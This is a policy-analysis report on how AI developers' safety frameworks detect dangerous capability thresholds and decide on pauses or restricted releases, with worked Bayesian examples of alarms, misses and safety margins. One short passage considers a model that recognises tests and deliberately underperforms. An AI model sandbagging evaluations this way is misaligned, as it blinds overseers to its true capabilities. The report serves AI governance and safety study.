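# Capability-Threshold Triggers in AI Developers' Safety Frameworks: Mechanical Detection, Human Decision

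## The parts of a trigger and the reason for separating them

Frontier AI safety frameworks are policies in which the companies that build the most capable AI models explain how they will manage the risk of catastrophe. Their central promise is usually that when a model becomes able to do a specified dangerous thing, the company will hold back its release, or stop work on stronger models, until better protections are ready. A trigger is the whole process leading from test evidence to that decision. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Most such risk management remains voluntary.

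In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Holden Karnofsky considered what a company should do if its new model might be able to coach an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. The amateur has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. If the model would give such a person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, the company may release it only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The company must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run it, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. If the company cannot do these things, it should neither deploy nor store the model.

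Such a trigger has four parts. The first is the capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the company says a model needs stronger safeguards or a halt. Here it is the ability to give the amateur that chance of success. The second is the detector, which consists of the tests and the rule for interpreting them to determine whether the model has crossed the threshold. The third is the person or body with the authority to decide, such as a chief executive or a board committee. The fourth is the response, which may be added safeguards, release to a restricted group of users, or a pause in training.

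### Detectors, and the people behind them

Nobody can test for the weapons threshold directly, because that would mean giving amateurs the model and waiting to see whether they built the weapon. Karnofsky's primer lists substitutes. Volunteers can attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen. Human experts can play the part of the model over a chat channel, which shows which steps advice helps with most. The cheapest substitutes are sets of biology and chemistry questions, which were the most common kind of test in 2024. These questions are much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may still be of little use to a terrorist.

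A company can allow for this gap with an alert threshold, a test score set below the capability threshold by a safety margin so that the alarm comes early. Scores also depend on elicitation, which is testers' use of tools, prompts and training to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation can produce a miss, in which the detector does not fire although the model has crossed the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of true crossings that the detector catches. A model that has merely memorised similar questions can produce a false alarm, in which the detector fires although the model has not crossed. Both errors affect the decision that follows.

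A company may also run out of tests before it can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the "cannot rule out" standard, the company treats the threshold as crossed unless the evidence shows that the model is still below it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) takes a similar position, based on the "limit eval", the hardest test of a capability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. If a model does well on that test, the company has no practical way left to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and Karnofsky argues that the company should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

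In the proposed design, the company fixes the rule for interpreting test results before anyone sees them. Actual practice is looser. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve policies by a non-profit that tests AI models, most companies compare evaluation results with a capability threshold to determine whether a model has crossed it. But the early thresholds used phrases such as "significantly enabling a non-expert" (Google) and "meaningfully improved assistance" (OpenAI), which, as Karnofsky pointed out, leave a lot of room for interpretation in how to test for them. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, permitted the company to deploy or store a model if someone judged its capabilities to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

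It is often hard to tell who makes the decision. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (March 2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment and with named decision bodies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Both findings can be true, since a company can name a committee without giving it the final say. A few frameworks are clearer. At the Korean company Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision, and OpenAI's board may reverse a decision by the company's leadership.

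### Where the idea came from

In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which lists five components of such a policy. Limits are the observations that would indicate that further scaling is unsafe, and protections are the safeguards needed to contain the danger. Evaluation is the set of procedures for catching early warning signs. Response is the developer's readiness to pause if dangerous abilities outrun the protections, and accountability is how others can verify that the developer keeps its commitments. The list has no separate entry for the person who decides. METR was not sure that anyone could build tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

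Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in the same month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, wrote about it in 2024 under the name "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs the time. Karnofsky called the capability a tripwire and proposed five criteria for a good one:

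- It should connect to a plausible threat.
- The safeguards should be hard to build, because a company can simply adopt the easy ones at once.
- The possible damage should be very large: a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.
- The description should be exact enough to guide the design of limit evals.
- The capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon.

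Under the second criterion, a threshold qualifies only if the response to it is demanding, so a company with a well-chosen trigger will usually have a reason to regret having it when it fires.

### Capability, risk and compute

Capability thresholds use capability as a proxy for danger, and there are two alternatives to them. One is a risk threshold, which directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider risk thresholds ideal in theory but unusable on their own in practice, because estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly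 on the capability thresholds. They think even a risk threshold should inform a decision without determining it.

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators and officials have favoured this measure. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, and a former US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26. A developer knows the figure early and can hardly dispute it. But Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, warns that a small model may have harmful abilities and a large one only benign ones. Koessler and colleagues and the Forum both recommend compute only as a first filter. Capability thresholds, the most common kind in company frameworks, are a compromise,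 because among these three measures, the easier one is to detect mechanically, the less it reveals about danger.

### Holding back a release and pausing training

A release trigger keeps a model from users until safeguards are ready, while a pause trigger stops the company from training or developing further. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework contained both. The company could not deploy a model that scored "high" or "critical" after safeguards, and it could not further develop one that scored "critical".

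Halting deployment and halting development address different dangers. Keeping a model from customers is enough to stop them from misusing it, but not if thieves might take the weights or if the next model would be more dangerous. In METR's weapons example, a developer that could not prevent misuse would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally, and one that could not secure the weights would have to avoid developing further models with such abilities.

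Committing to pause also puts a developer at a greater disadvantage, because competitors can keep training. To address this, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme, which Lawfare, a legal publication, described in 2026. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. They resume when the model meets defined safety thresholds. However, an agreement among competitors to stop work may breach antitrust law, and a stronger commitment carries more legal risk.

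### Three ways to join the alarm to the response

Triggers also differ in how much they leave for people to decide after the test results are in. The two-step trigger, the design this report examines, has two versions.

| Arrangement | What declares the crossing | What settles the response | Can the company carry on unchanged after an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | A fixed rule | The same rule | No |
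| Two-step trigger, people may cancel | A fixed rule | People, who may decide on no response | Yes, by a decision |
| Two-step trigger, people may only choose | A fixed rule | People, choosing from a set list | No |
| Overall judgement | People weighing all the evidence | The same people | No separate alarm exists |

An automatic rule is attractive because it applies even when the people in charge would most like it not to. They hold no meeting where a rival's launch could influence the decision, and outsiders need to check only the score and whether the company stopped. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success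 rate. The drawback of an automatic rule is that its drafters must choose the right response to a situation they have never seen.

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) makes a serious case for overall judgement, though Karnofsky is an interested party, having joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the revision that moved the company towards this arrangement. Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment helps if its drafters foresaw the future correctly. If they did not, it makes the right action harder, and staff who find a requirement unreasonable may satisfy its letter and neglect its purpose. The evidence may also be inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. People who weigh all the evidence can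 report that uncertainty, while a detector that outputs only "crossed" or "not crossed" cannot.

The two-step trigger keeps the fixed alarm but not the fixed response. METR's 2023 proposal had an escape clause that resembles the version with a power to cancel. A developer could continue past its limits if it judged the risk from other developers' scaling unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it. To make cancelling embarrassing, the clause required the developer to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

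Google DeepMind's 2024 framework came nearer to the version in which people only choose the response. It let the company select safeguards case by case instead of assigning particular ones to each threshold. If a model reached an evaluation threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google would put deployment or development on hold, or take further measures such as more precise early-warning tests. The stated aim was to avoid releasing any model with a critical capability unprotected. Still, this version is only as strong as the mildest response it allows. If more testing counts as a response, a company can choose that and carry on, which in effect cancels the trigger.

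### The argument over separation

The reason for separating the alarm from the response is that a company can define the test before it trains a model, but can't yet know the circumstances in which it will have to respond. It can set the tasks, passing score and elicitation standard in advance, and an outside tester can repeat the work. The response, however, depends on whether the company's safeguards are ready when the alarm goes off, how far behind its competitors are, and whether a halt would move governments to act. Karnofsky argues that whether a unilateral pause would help depends heavily on the state of the evidence and of politics at the time.

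Separating detection from decision should also protect the finding. When declaring a crossing automatically brings a ruinous response, the people responsible for declaring it are under pressure not to. Under Anthropic's earlier policy Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe the company had made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, report the same incentive as one of Anthropic's reasons for changing the policy. This incentive is usually given as an argument for overall judgement, but it supports a two-step trigger at least as well. An alarm is easier to admit when it commits nobody to a halt, and a rule fixed in advance leaves less to argue about. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong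 post of 2026, argues for committing beforehand to the margins that lead to escalation, because anyone who wants to explain an alarm away must then justify doing so. Some of the pressure will move back to the choice of tests and the effort put into elicitation.

However, discretion may also let a company excuse itself from a commitment that becomes burdensome. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development. They also found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments between February and August 2025. Their study scores documents and cannot show what happens inside the companies, but the documents are beginning to have legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as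 a violation remains unclear. A fixed detector would give a regulator at least one thing to check.

The suspicion applies most strongly to a power to cancel, and less to a power to choose from a list if every option on it is burdensome. It also applies to automatic rules as long as the company that wrote them can change them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), describes Anthropic abandoning earlier commitments on the ground that competitors would not hold back. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time".

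For a single company, the practical difference between an automatic rule and a two-step trigger is what it must do in public to carry on. It must break or amend an automatic rule, whereas under a two-step trigger with public alarms it must proceed with the alarm on record and give its reasons. It is unclear how much that record would restrain a company. Williams and Freund expect a company that publishes a report of unacceptably high risk and justifies deploying anyway to face less of a reaction than one that deploys in breach of a commitment to pause.

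## What misses and false alarms do to the decision

Neither an alarm nor the lack of one proves whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The weight to give either result depends on how often the detector errs and how likely a crossing was before testing. All numbers in the following example are illustrative.

### What an alarm is worth

If 100 of 1,000 new models have crossed the threshold, the chance that a given model has crossed is 10% before any test. The detector has a sensitivity of 80%, so it fires on 80 of the 100 and misses 20. Its false-alarm rate is 10%, so it also fires on 90 of the 900 models that have not crossed.

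| | Detector fires | Detector stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has crossed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Model has not crossed | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 alarms, 80 are true, so an alarm raises the chance of a crossing from 10% to 47%. Of the 830 silences, 20 are misses, so silence lowers the chance to 2.4%. This is Bayes' rule, which in general gives the chance after an alarm as

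prior × sensitivity ÷ (prior × sensitivity + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate).

The share of alarms that are correct is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. More than half of the alarms are false, even though the detector raises no alarm for nine in ten of the models that have not crossed the threshold, because far more models are below the threshold than above it.

To turn a probability into a decision, the company also needs to know how large a loss each mistake causes. Suppose a pause causes a loss of 1 unit, whether or not the model has crossed the threshold, and releasing a crossed model without stronger safeguards causes a loss of 20. The 20 is an average, since many such releases would end without a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues warn that capability thresholds can become too restrictive if their drafters ignore likelihood, because malicious people may not get access to the model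 and society may strengthen its defences. If the probability of a crossing is p, the average loss is 20p from releasing the model and 1 from pausing, so pausing is better whenever p is above 5%.

So the company should pause after an alarm, when the probability that the model has the capability is 47%, and release if there is no alarm, when the probability is 2.4%. Given these losses, pausing is justified at any probability above 5%. An executive who cancels an alarm because it is probably false is instead requiring a probability above 50%.

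### When silence stops being enough

If the prior rises to 50% and the detector stays the same, 500 of 1,000 models have crossed the threshold. The detector catches 400 of them and misses 100, and it does not flag 450 of the 500 that have not crossed. A model that the detector does not flag therefore has a 100 in 550, or 18%, chance of having crossed. That is more than three times the bar, so the result that justified release before no longer does.

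With these costs and error rates, test results can change the decision only when the prior is between about 0.7% and about 19%. If the prior is higher, the company should pause even without an alarm, and if it is lower, the company should release the model even after one.

This is the logic behind the "cannot rule out" standard. As models improve, the prior probability of a crossing rises, and eventually a negative result from an imperfect detector can't lower it enough to justify release. The company can then use a better detector or act as though the model has crossed the threshold. At a prior of 50%, a detector with the same false-alarm rate would have to catch more than 95% of crossings for a negative result to justify release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, holds that current tests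 are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same rule in terms of odds and calculates how much testing is needed to meet it. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from a needless delay. Release is justified when the odds of danger after the test are no higher than 1 to L. If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, a clean result has to cut the odds a hundredfold. Kaur calculates how many prompts in a row must produce no harmful answer to achieve that, when the test has to distinguish a model that misbehaves at a given rate from one that misbehaves at half that rate. It takes 915 prompts for a rate of one in 100, 9,204 for one in 1,000, and 92,097 for one in 10,000. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

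Those figures concern how often a model gives harmful answers, while a capability threshold concerns what a skilled person could get out of it. Testing for capability is more promising because a skilled tester doesn't have to wait for a rare event. Suppose a testing campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Kaur calculates that one failed campaign would be as reassuring as a clean run of about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-1,000 harm. But testers can know the 90% figure only if they try the method on a model that certainly has the ability, which Kaur calls a positive control. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none publish the results. Outsiders who read that a test was negative therefore usually can't tell whether its sensitivity is nearer 95% or 50%.

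### Cancelling alarms and adding pauses

If the company releases all 1,000 models, it has 100 unprotected crossings with a loss of 20 each, an average loss of 2.0 per model. If it pauses every model, the average loss is 1.0. An automatic rule that pauses after every alarm leads to 170 pauses and 20 unprotected crossings, for an average loss of 0.17 + 0.40 = 0.57.

Misses account for 0.40 of that total, false alarms for 0.09 and justified pauses for the remaining 0.08. A company with money to improve its detector should therefore spend it mainly on sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% would reduce the total to 0.38, while eliminating every false alarm would reduce it only to 0.48.

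Next, suppose reviewers can cancel an alarm, as in the first version of the two-step trigger, and they uphold 90% of true alarms but only 30% of false ones. They uphold 72 of the 80 true alarms and 27 of the 90 false ones, so the company pauses 99 times instead of 170. That reduces the loss by 0.071 per model. But the company also releases eight more models that crossed the threshold, which adds 0.16. The total loss is 0.66 per model, higher than with no reviewers.

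The reviewers do worse than the automatic rule because 8 of the 71 alarms they cancel (11%) are true, and release is justified only when that share is below 5%. They can tell true alarms from false ones, but not well enough when cancelling a true alarm is 20 times as harmful as a pause. To break even, they would have to uphold about 96% of true alarms. With their current skill, they would improve on the automatic rule only if cancelling a true alarm were less than about nine times as harmful as a pause (71 ÷ 8).

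In the reverse case, they can never cancel an alarm but may order a pause when the detector raises no alarm. They are also much less skilled, catching only 30% of the misses (six out of 20) and wrongly pausing 5% of the 810 models that the detector correctly passed (about 41). The company now pauses about 217 times and has 14 unprotected crossings. The cost is 0.50, better than the automatic rule.

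| Arrangement | Pauses per 1,000 models | Unprotected crossings per 1,000 models | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 0 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Always pause | 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Automatic rule | 170 | 20 | 0.57 |
| Reviewers may cancel an alarm | 99 | 28 | 0.66 |
| Reviewers may add a pause after silence | 217 | 14 | 0.50 |
| Reviewers may do both | 146 | 22 | 0.59 |
| Infallible reviewers, who see only alarms | 80 | 20 | 0.48 |

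The last row shows the best result possible from reviewing only alarms. Reviewers who never made a mistake would cancel all 90 false alarms and uphold all 80 true ones, but the cost would still be 0.48 because they would never see the 20 missed models. Mediocre reviewers who check models that raised no alarm do almost as well.

Companies tend to focus senior leaders' attention on alarms. Amazon's framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, requires the testing team to report any evaluation above the threshold to the senior vice president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders must then approve the safeguards before deployment. Results below the threshold go through the ordinary launch review. Given the arithmetic above, Amazon would have good reason to send its leaders some of those results too, with an account of how hard the testers tried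 to elicit the capability.

Reviewers may also uphold fewer than 90% of true alarms. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) lists among the barriers to good testing motivated reasoning, in which people dismiss early warnings as false positives and spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal, commonly when a deadline is close. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly observes that other priorities may override an accurate result. If deadline pressure reduced the share of true alarms upheld from 90% to 70%, the loss under the cancelling arrangement would rise to 0.96, hardly better than pausing every model.

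### Reviewers who share the detector's blind spot

These figures rest on two assumptions. The first is that a pause prevents all of the harm. It may not, for instance if thieves already have the weights or a competitor releases something similar. If a pause prevents only half of the harm, the bar for pausing rises from 5% to 10%. The expected loss is then 2.0 for always proceeding or always pausing, 1.37 for the automatic rule, 1.38 with reviewers who cancel pauses, and 1.36 with reviewers who add them. The order is the same, but the last three figures are almost equal, so who may order a pause matters much less when pausing works badly.

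The other assumption, that the reviewers' errors are independent of the detector's, is harder to defend. When weak elicitation has caused a miss, reviewers who work from the same test reports will see the same low scores and cannot tell the missed model from a safe one. They will then pause missed models at the same 5% rate as safe ones. They catch one of every 20 misses instead of six, and the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.59. The review had improved on the automatic rule, but now it does slightly worse because it adds false alarms and catches almost no misses.

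Shared evidence does even more damage when the reviewers can cancel alarms. If they have no information beyond the score, they can't distinguish true alarms from false ones. If they cancel half of each, the company pauses 85 times and releases 60 unprotected models that have crossed the threshold, for a loss of 1.29 per model. Pausing every model without testing would result in a smaller loss.

A model that recognises tests and deliberately underperforms would be an extreme case of shared evidence. Kaur points out that the model's strategy for dealing with tests then filters every result. No combination of evaluations could reveal more than that strategy allows, however many the company ran.

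The reviewers therefore need their own evidence, from testers who have used other methods or had better access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators often work with limited access, information and time, which makes their evaluations less rigorous. They set out three levels of access. At the lowest, the evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and knows little else about it. The highest gives access to the model's internals and comprehensive information. They argue that more access can reduce misses, but makes security harder and requires more capacity. An outside team confined to the lowest level may well repeat the company's mistakes.

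### Many tests and one alarm

Real detectors consist of many tests, and companies run them repeatedly, so errors accumulate. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of firing on a model that has not crossed the threshold. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To keep the overall rate at 5%, the company would have to make each test strict enough to fire falsely only about once in 200 times, and stricter tests would miss more crossings. Clinical trial investigators face the same problem when they look repeatedly at accumulating data, and they deal with it by using stopping boundaries.

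How much this matters depends on the rule for combining the tests. Suppose two independent tests each have the original 80% sensitivity and 10% false-alarm rate. If either can raise the alarm, they catch 96% of crossings and fire on 19% of models that have not crossed. If both must fire, they catch 64% of crossings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With the example's costs, the average cost per model is 0.35 under the "any test" rule and 0.79 under the "all tests" rule, compared with 0.57 for one test alone. Requiring both tests to fire reduces false alarms but increases misses, which are the more costly error. Using three tests and raising the alarm when at least two fire has the lowest average cost of these options, 0.32.

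Bova and colleagues use an "any test" rule in their model, which rates a system's danger at the highest level that any test detects. The model leaves out false positives, so it can't measure how many false alarms the rule would cause.

The choice of rule also determines how a company could cheat. Under an "all tests" rule, each added test makes an alarm less likely. With ten independent tests of 80% sensitivity, all ten would fire for only 11% of models that had crossed the threshold. A company that wanted to avoid an alarm could therefore add more tests and describe the result as unusually thorough. To prevent this, the company should fix the list of tests in advance as well as the passing scores. Bova and colleagues describe a related danger, that people who have dismissed a warning will write new tests to support the dismissal.

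Tests are rarely independent, and their overlap reduces the gains. Kaur gives the standard correction for test prompts that come in families, such as rewordings of the same request. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, a set of prompts carries about 29% of the information that the same number of independent prompts would. A suite of 520 prompts would then be worth about 150 independent ones.

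### How far below the threshold to set the alert

A correct detection can also come too late. Safeguards take time to build, so a company that starts only when a model crosses the threshold will have a dangerous model and no safeguards ready. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, therefore describes evaluations meant to show when a system is approaching a threshold. The size of the safety margin depends on how fast capabilities are growing, how often the company tests, and how long the safeguards take to build.

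METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose a company tests its best model every three months and needs three months to put safeguards in place. In the worst case, it runs a test just before its models reach the alert threshold. It then takes three months for the next test to detect the crossing and three more to put the safeguards in place. At that rate, ability grows over those six months by a factor of 2^(6 ÷ 3.6), or about 3.2, so the alert threshold must be a factor of 3.2 below the capability threshold. If measured ability may be only half of true ability, the margin must double to about 6.3.

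These factors leave little time under a real proposal. One of the LessWrong posts on triggers proposes that OpenAI halt at a time horizon of two months, or about 330 working hours. Dividing by a margin of 6.3 puts the alert at roughly 52 hours. According to Kinniment and colleagues, the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, so the alert would go off after about one more doubling.

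The factor of two is a modest allowance for measurement error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the basic margin between 2.9 and 3.6. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's task times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would raise the margin to 7.3.

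For an individual model the uncertainty may be much greater. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. To protect against an error that large, a company would need a margin of about 17, which would put the alert for the two-month threshold at 19 hours. The best public models have already passed that, so an alert early enough to be safe would fire immediately, and the company would be back to treating the threshold as if a model may already have crossed it.

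The pace of progress also changes. Cotra writes that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of slightly under two in six months, so a margin that was adequate then would be too small now. Difficulty may also rise unevenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If tasks of several weeks also differ little in difficulty, models could exceed a safety margin there much faster than the trend implies.

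The calculation also assumes that the first test after the models pass the alert threshold detects the crossing. With a sensitivity of 80%, one test in five will miss it. If the company has to wait for the next test, growth continues for nine months instead of six and the margin rises from 3.2 to 5.7. Bova and colleagues model such delays. They rank tests by the level of danger that each can detect, and show that the chance of never detecting a crossing falls exponentially with the amount of testing power between the threshold and the model's true level. In one illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With modest but even testing across the whole range, the chance of never detecting the crossing is just under 10%. If testing becomes very weak above level 6, the chance rises to 40%. If the threshold lies beyond the point where testing weakens, the chance exceeds 80%.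 So a company that puts an alert below the threshold still needs good tests above the threshold, in case the early ones fail.

Testing more often and preparing safeguards in advance are easier ways to shrink the margin than improving measurement. With monthly tests and the same three months for safeguards, the basic factor falls from 3.2 to 2.2. If the safeguards are also ready in advance, it falls to 1.2. But false alarms accumulate faster with more frequent testing. At a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one in a year is 46% with monthly testing, compared with 19% with quarterly testing.

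An early alert also fires by design on models that have not reached the capability threshold, and these alerts are false alarms relative to that threshold. They cause little disruption if the company responds by starting to build safeguards, but a great deal if it stops work. A large margin between the alert and the threshold therefore suits a mild response, and a company that commits to a full pause whenever the alert fires will be tempted to set the alert at a higher capability level.

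### Which error costs more

Everything so far has assumed the ratio of 20 to 1. Philosophers of science have long discussed how such ratios should affect the standard of proof. The argument from inductive risk, which goes back to Richard Rudner in 1953, holds that the evidence people require before accepting a hypothesis should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) uses signal detection theory, the mathematics of where to put the cutoff on a noisy measurement, to turn this argument into a formula for AI regulation.

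The formula compares the probability that a crossed model would get a particular score with the probability that an uncrossed one would. The alarm should fire whenever the first probability divided by the second exceeds a critical value. That value is the odds against a crossing, multiplied by how much worse a false alarm is than a correct release and divided by how much worse a miss is than a correct pause. In the worked example, the odds against a crossing are 9 to 1, a false alarm is 1 unit worse than a correct release, and a miss is 19 units worse than a correct pause. The critical value is therefore 9 ÷ 19, or about 0.47, so the alarm should fire even on a score that a crossed model is only half as likely to get as an uncrossed one.

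The detector's cutoff in the example is far too high. If scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal spread, as Kaivanto assumes, its critical value is about 1.6. Lowering the cutoff to the best position raises sensitivity from 80% to 92% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 24%, and it reduces the cost from 0.57 to 0.46. This is a larger reduction than infallible review of alarms achieved, and it requires no reviewers. At a prior of 50%, the best cutoff would be so low that the detector would fire on 99% of crossed models and 63% of safe ones. As a crossing becomes more probable or more costly, the best fixed rule gets closer to treating every model as crossed.

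Kaivanto distinguishes three versions of the precautionary principle, which treat the costs of misses and false alarms differently. The weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, says that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. It leaves both costs in the calculation. The strong version, which a group of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed at Wingspread in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and does not mention costs. A super-strong version forbids the activity "until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Industry groups have answered with an innovation principle, whose strongest form takes the opposite position, that speculative harms should not hold back concrete benefits.

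Kaivanto argues that the weak versions of the two principles are compatible, because both require an honest estimate of the harm each error does. The extreme versions in effect treat one error as infinitely harmful, so no evidence can change the decision. Like strong precaution, the "cannot rule out" standard places the burden of proof on the developer. How demanding it is depends on what counts as ruling something out. If the developer must show that there is less than a 5% chance that the model has the capability, the standard is the calculation above with a high prior. If it must show that the chance is zero, no model will pass and testing is pointless.

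Irreversibility should raise the ratio. Kaivanto draws on work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who in 1974 considered when to develop wilderness whose value people were still learning about. Preserved land can be developed later, but development can't be undone, so waiting has a value of its own as long as something remains to be learned. A pause is also reversible. The company can end it next month, when it may have better tests, but it can't recall published weights. Kaivanto counts the lost chance to learn as part of the harm done by a miss. Koessler and colleagues want developers to decide deliberately how many false alarms they will accept to avoid a miss, and to leave a larger margin of safety where the harm would be irreversible.

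Kaivanto also raises the most serious objection to using such a model for frontier AI. General-purpose models have an open-ended range of uses, good and bad, so nobody can list all the possible interventions and the losses from getting each one wrong. Opposing interest groups dispute the estimates of these losses that people do offer. If those groups also distrust the tests, they will rely only on their own estimates and reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

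This is a good reason not to let the formula make the decision, and Kaivanto does not propose that. But some of the conclusions need only a rough estimate of the loss. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, letting reviewers add pauses but not cancel alarms is the best of the workable arrangements in the table for any loss between about 9 and 56 times the cost of a pause. Two people who put the loss at 15 and 50 times that cost could therefore still choose the same arrangement. Letting reviewers cancel alarms but not add pauses is best when the loss is between about 1.4 and 8 times the cost of a pause.

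They do have to agree on whose losses count. A company bears most of the losses from its own pause, as it loses sales and falls behind competitors, while a catastrophe would harm mostly other people. If the company expects to bear only a third of the loss of 20, its ratio is about 7. At that ratio, the company's expected loss is lowest when reviewers may cancel alarms but may not add a pause.

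## Triggers tied to a single number, and how the number goes wrong

The most mechanical detectors compare one number with a fixed threshold. Legislators have used the amount of training computation, at least one company has used benchmark scores, and a 2026 proposal would use the length of the tasks a model can complete. Each measure gives outsiders something to check, but a detector that relies on it can fire, or fail to fire, for reasons that have little to do with danger.

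### Counting operations

Developers usually estimate training compute by multiplying six by the model's number of parameters and by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations to train, which is just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it above the threshold, though the extra text would hardly make it more dangerous.

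Sampling error and weak elicitation can't distort a compute count, and a model can't influence it by recognising a test. But a fixed compute threshold misses more of the dangerous models as training methods improve. The LessWrong post that proposes the two-month rule cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that pre-training efficiency doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% interval). At those rates, a developer could reach the same capability after two years with between a third and a fortieth of the compute. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then catch more harmless models.

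Developers can use compute as a first filter to decide when to test a model, so that a false alarm causes only an unnecessary round of tests. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the leaders, requires a full evaluation of any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. Effective compute adjusts for better training methods. The developer must also repeat the evaluation at least every six months, because new tools and further training can improve a model without another large training run.

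### Scoring a benchmark

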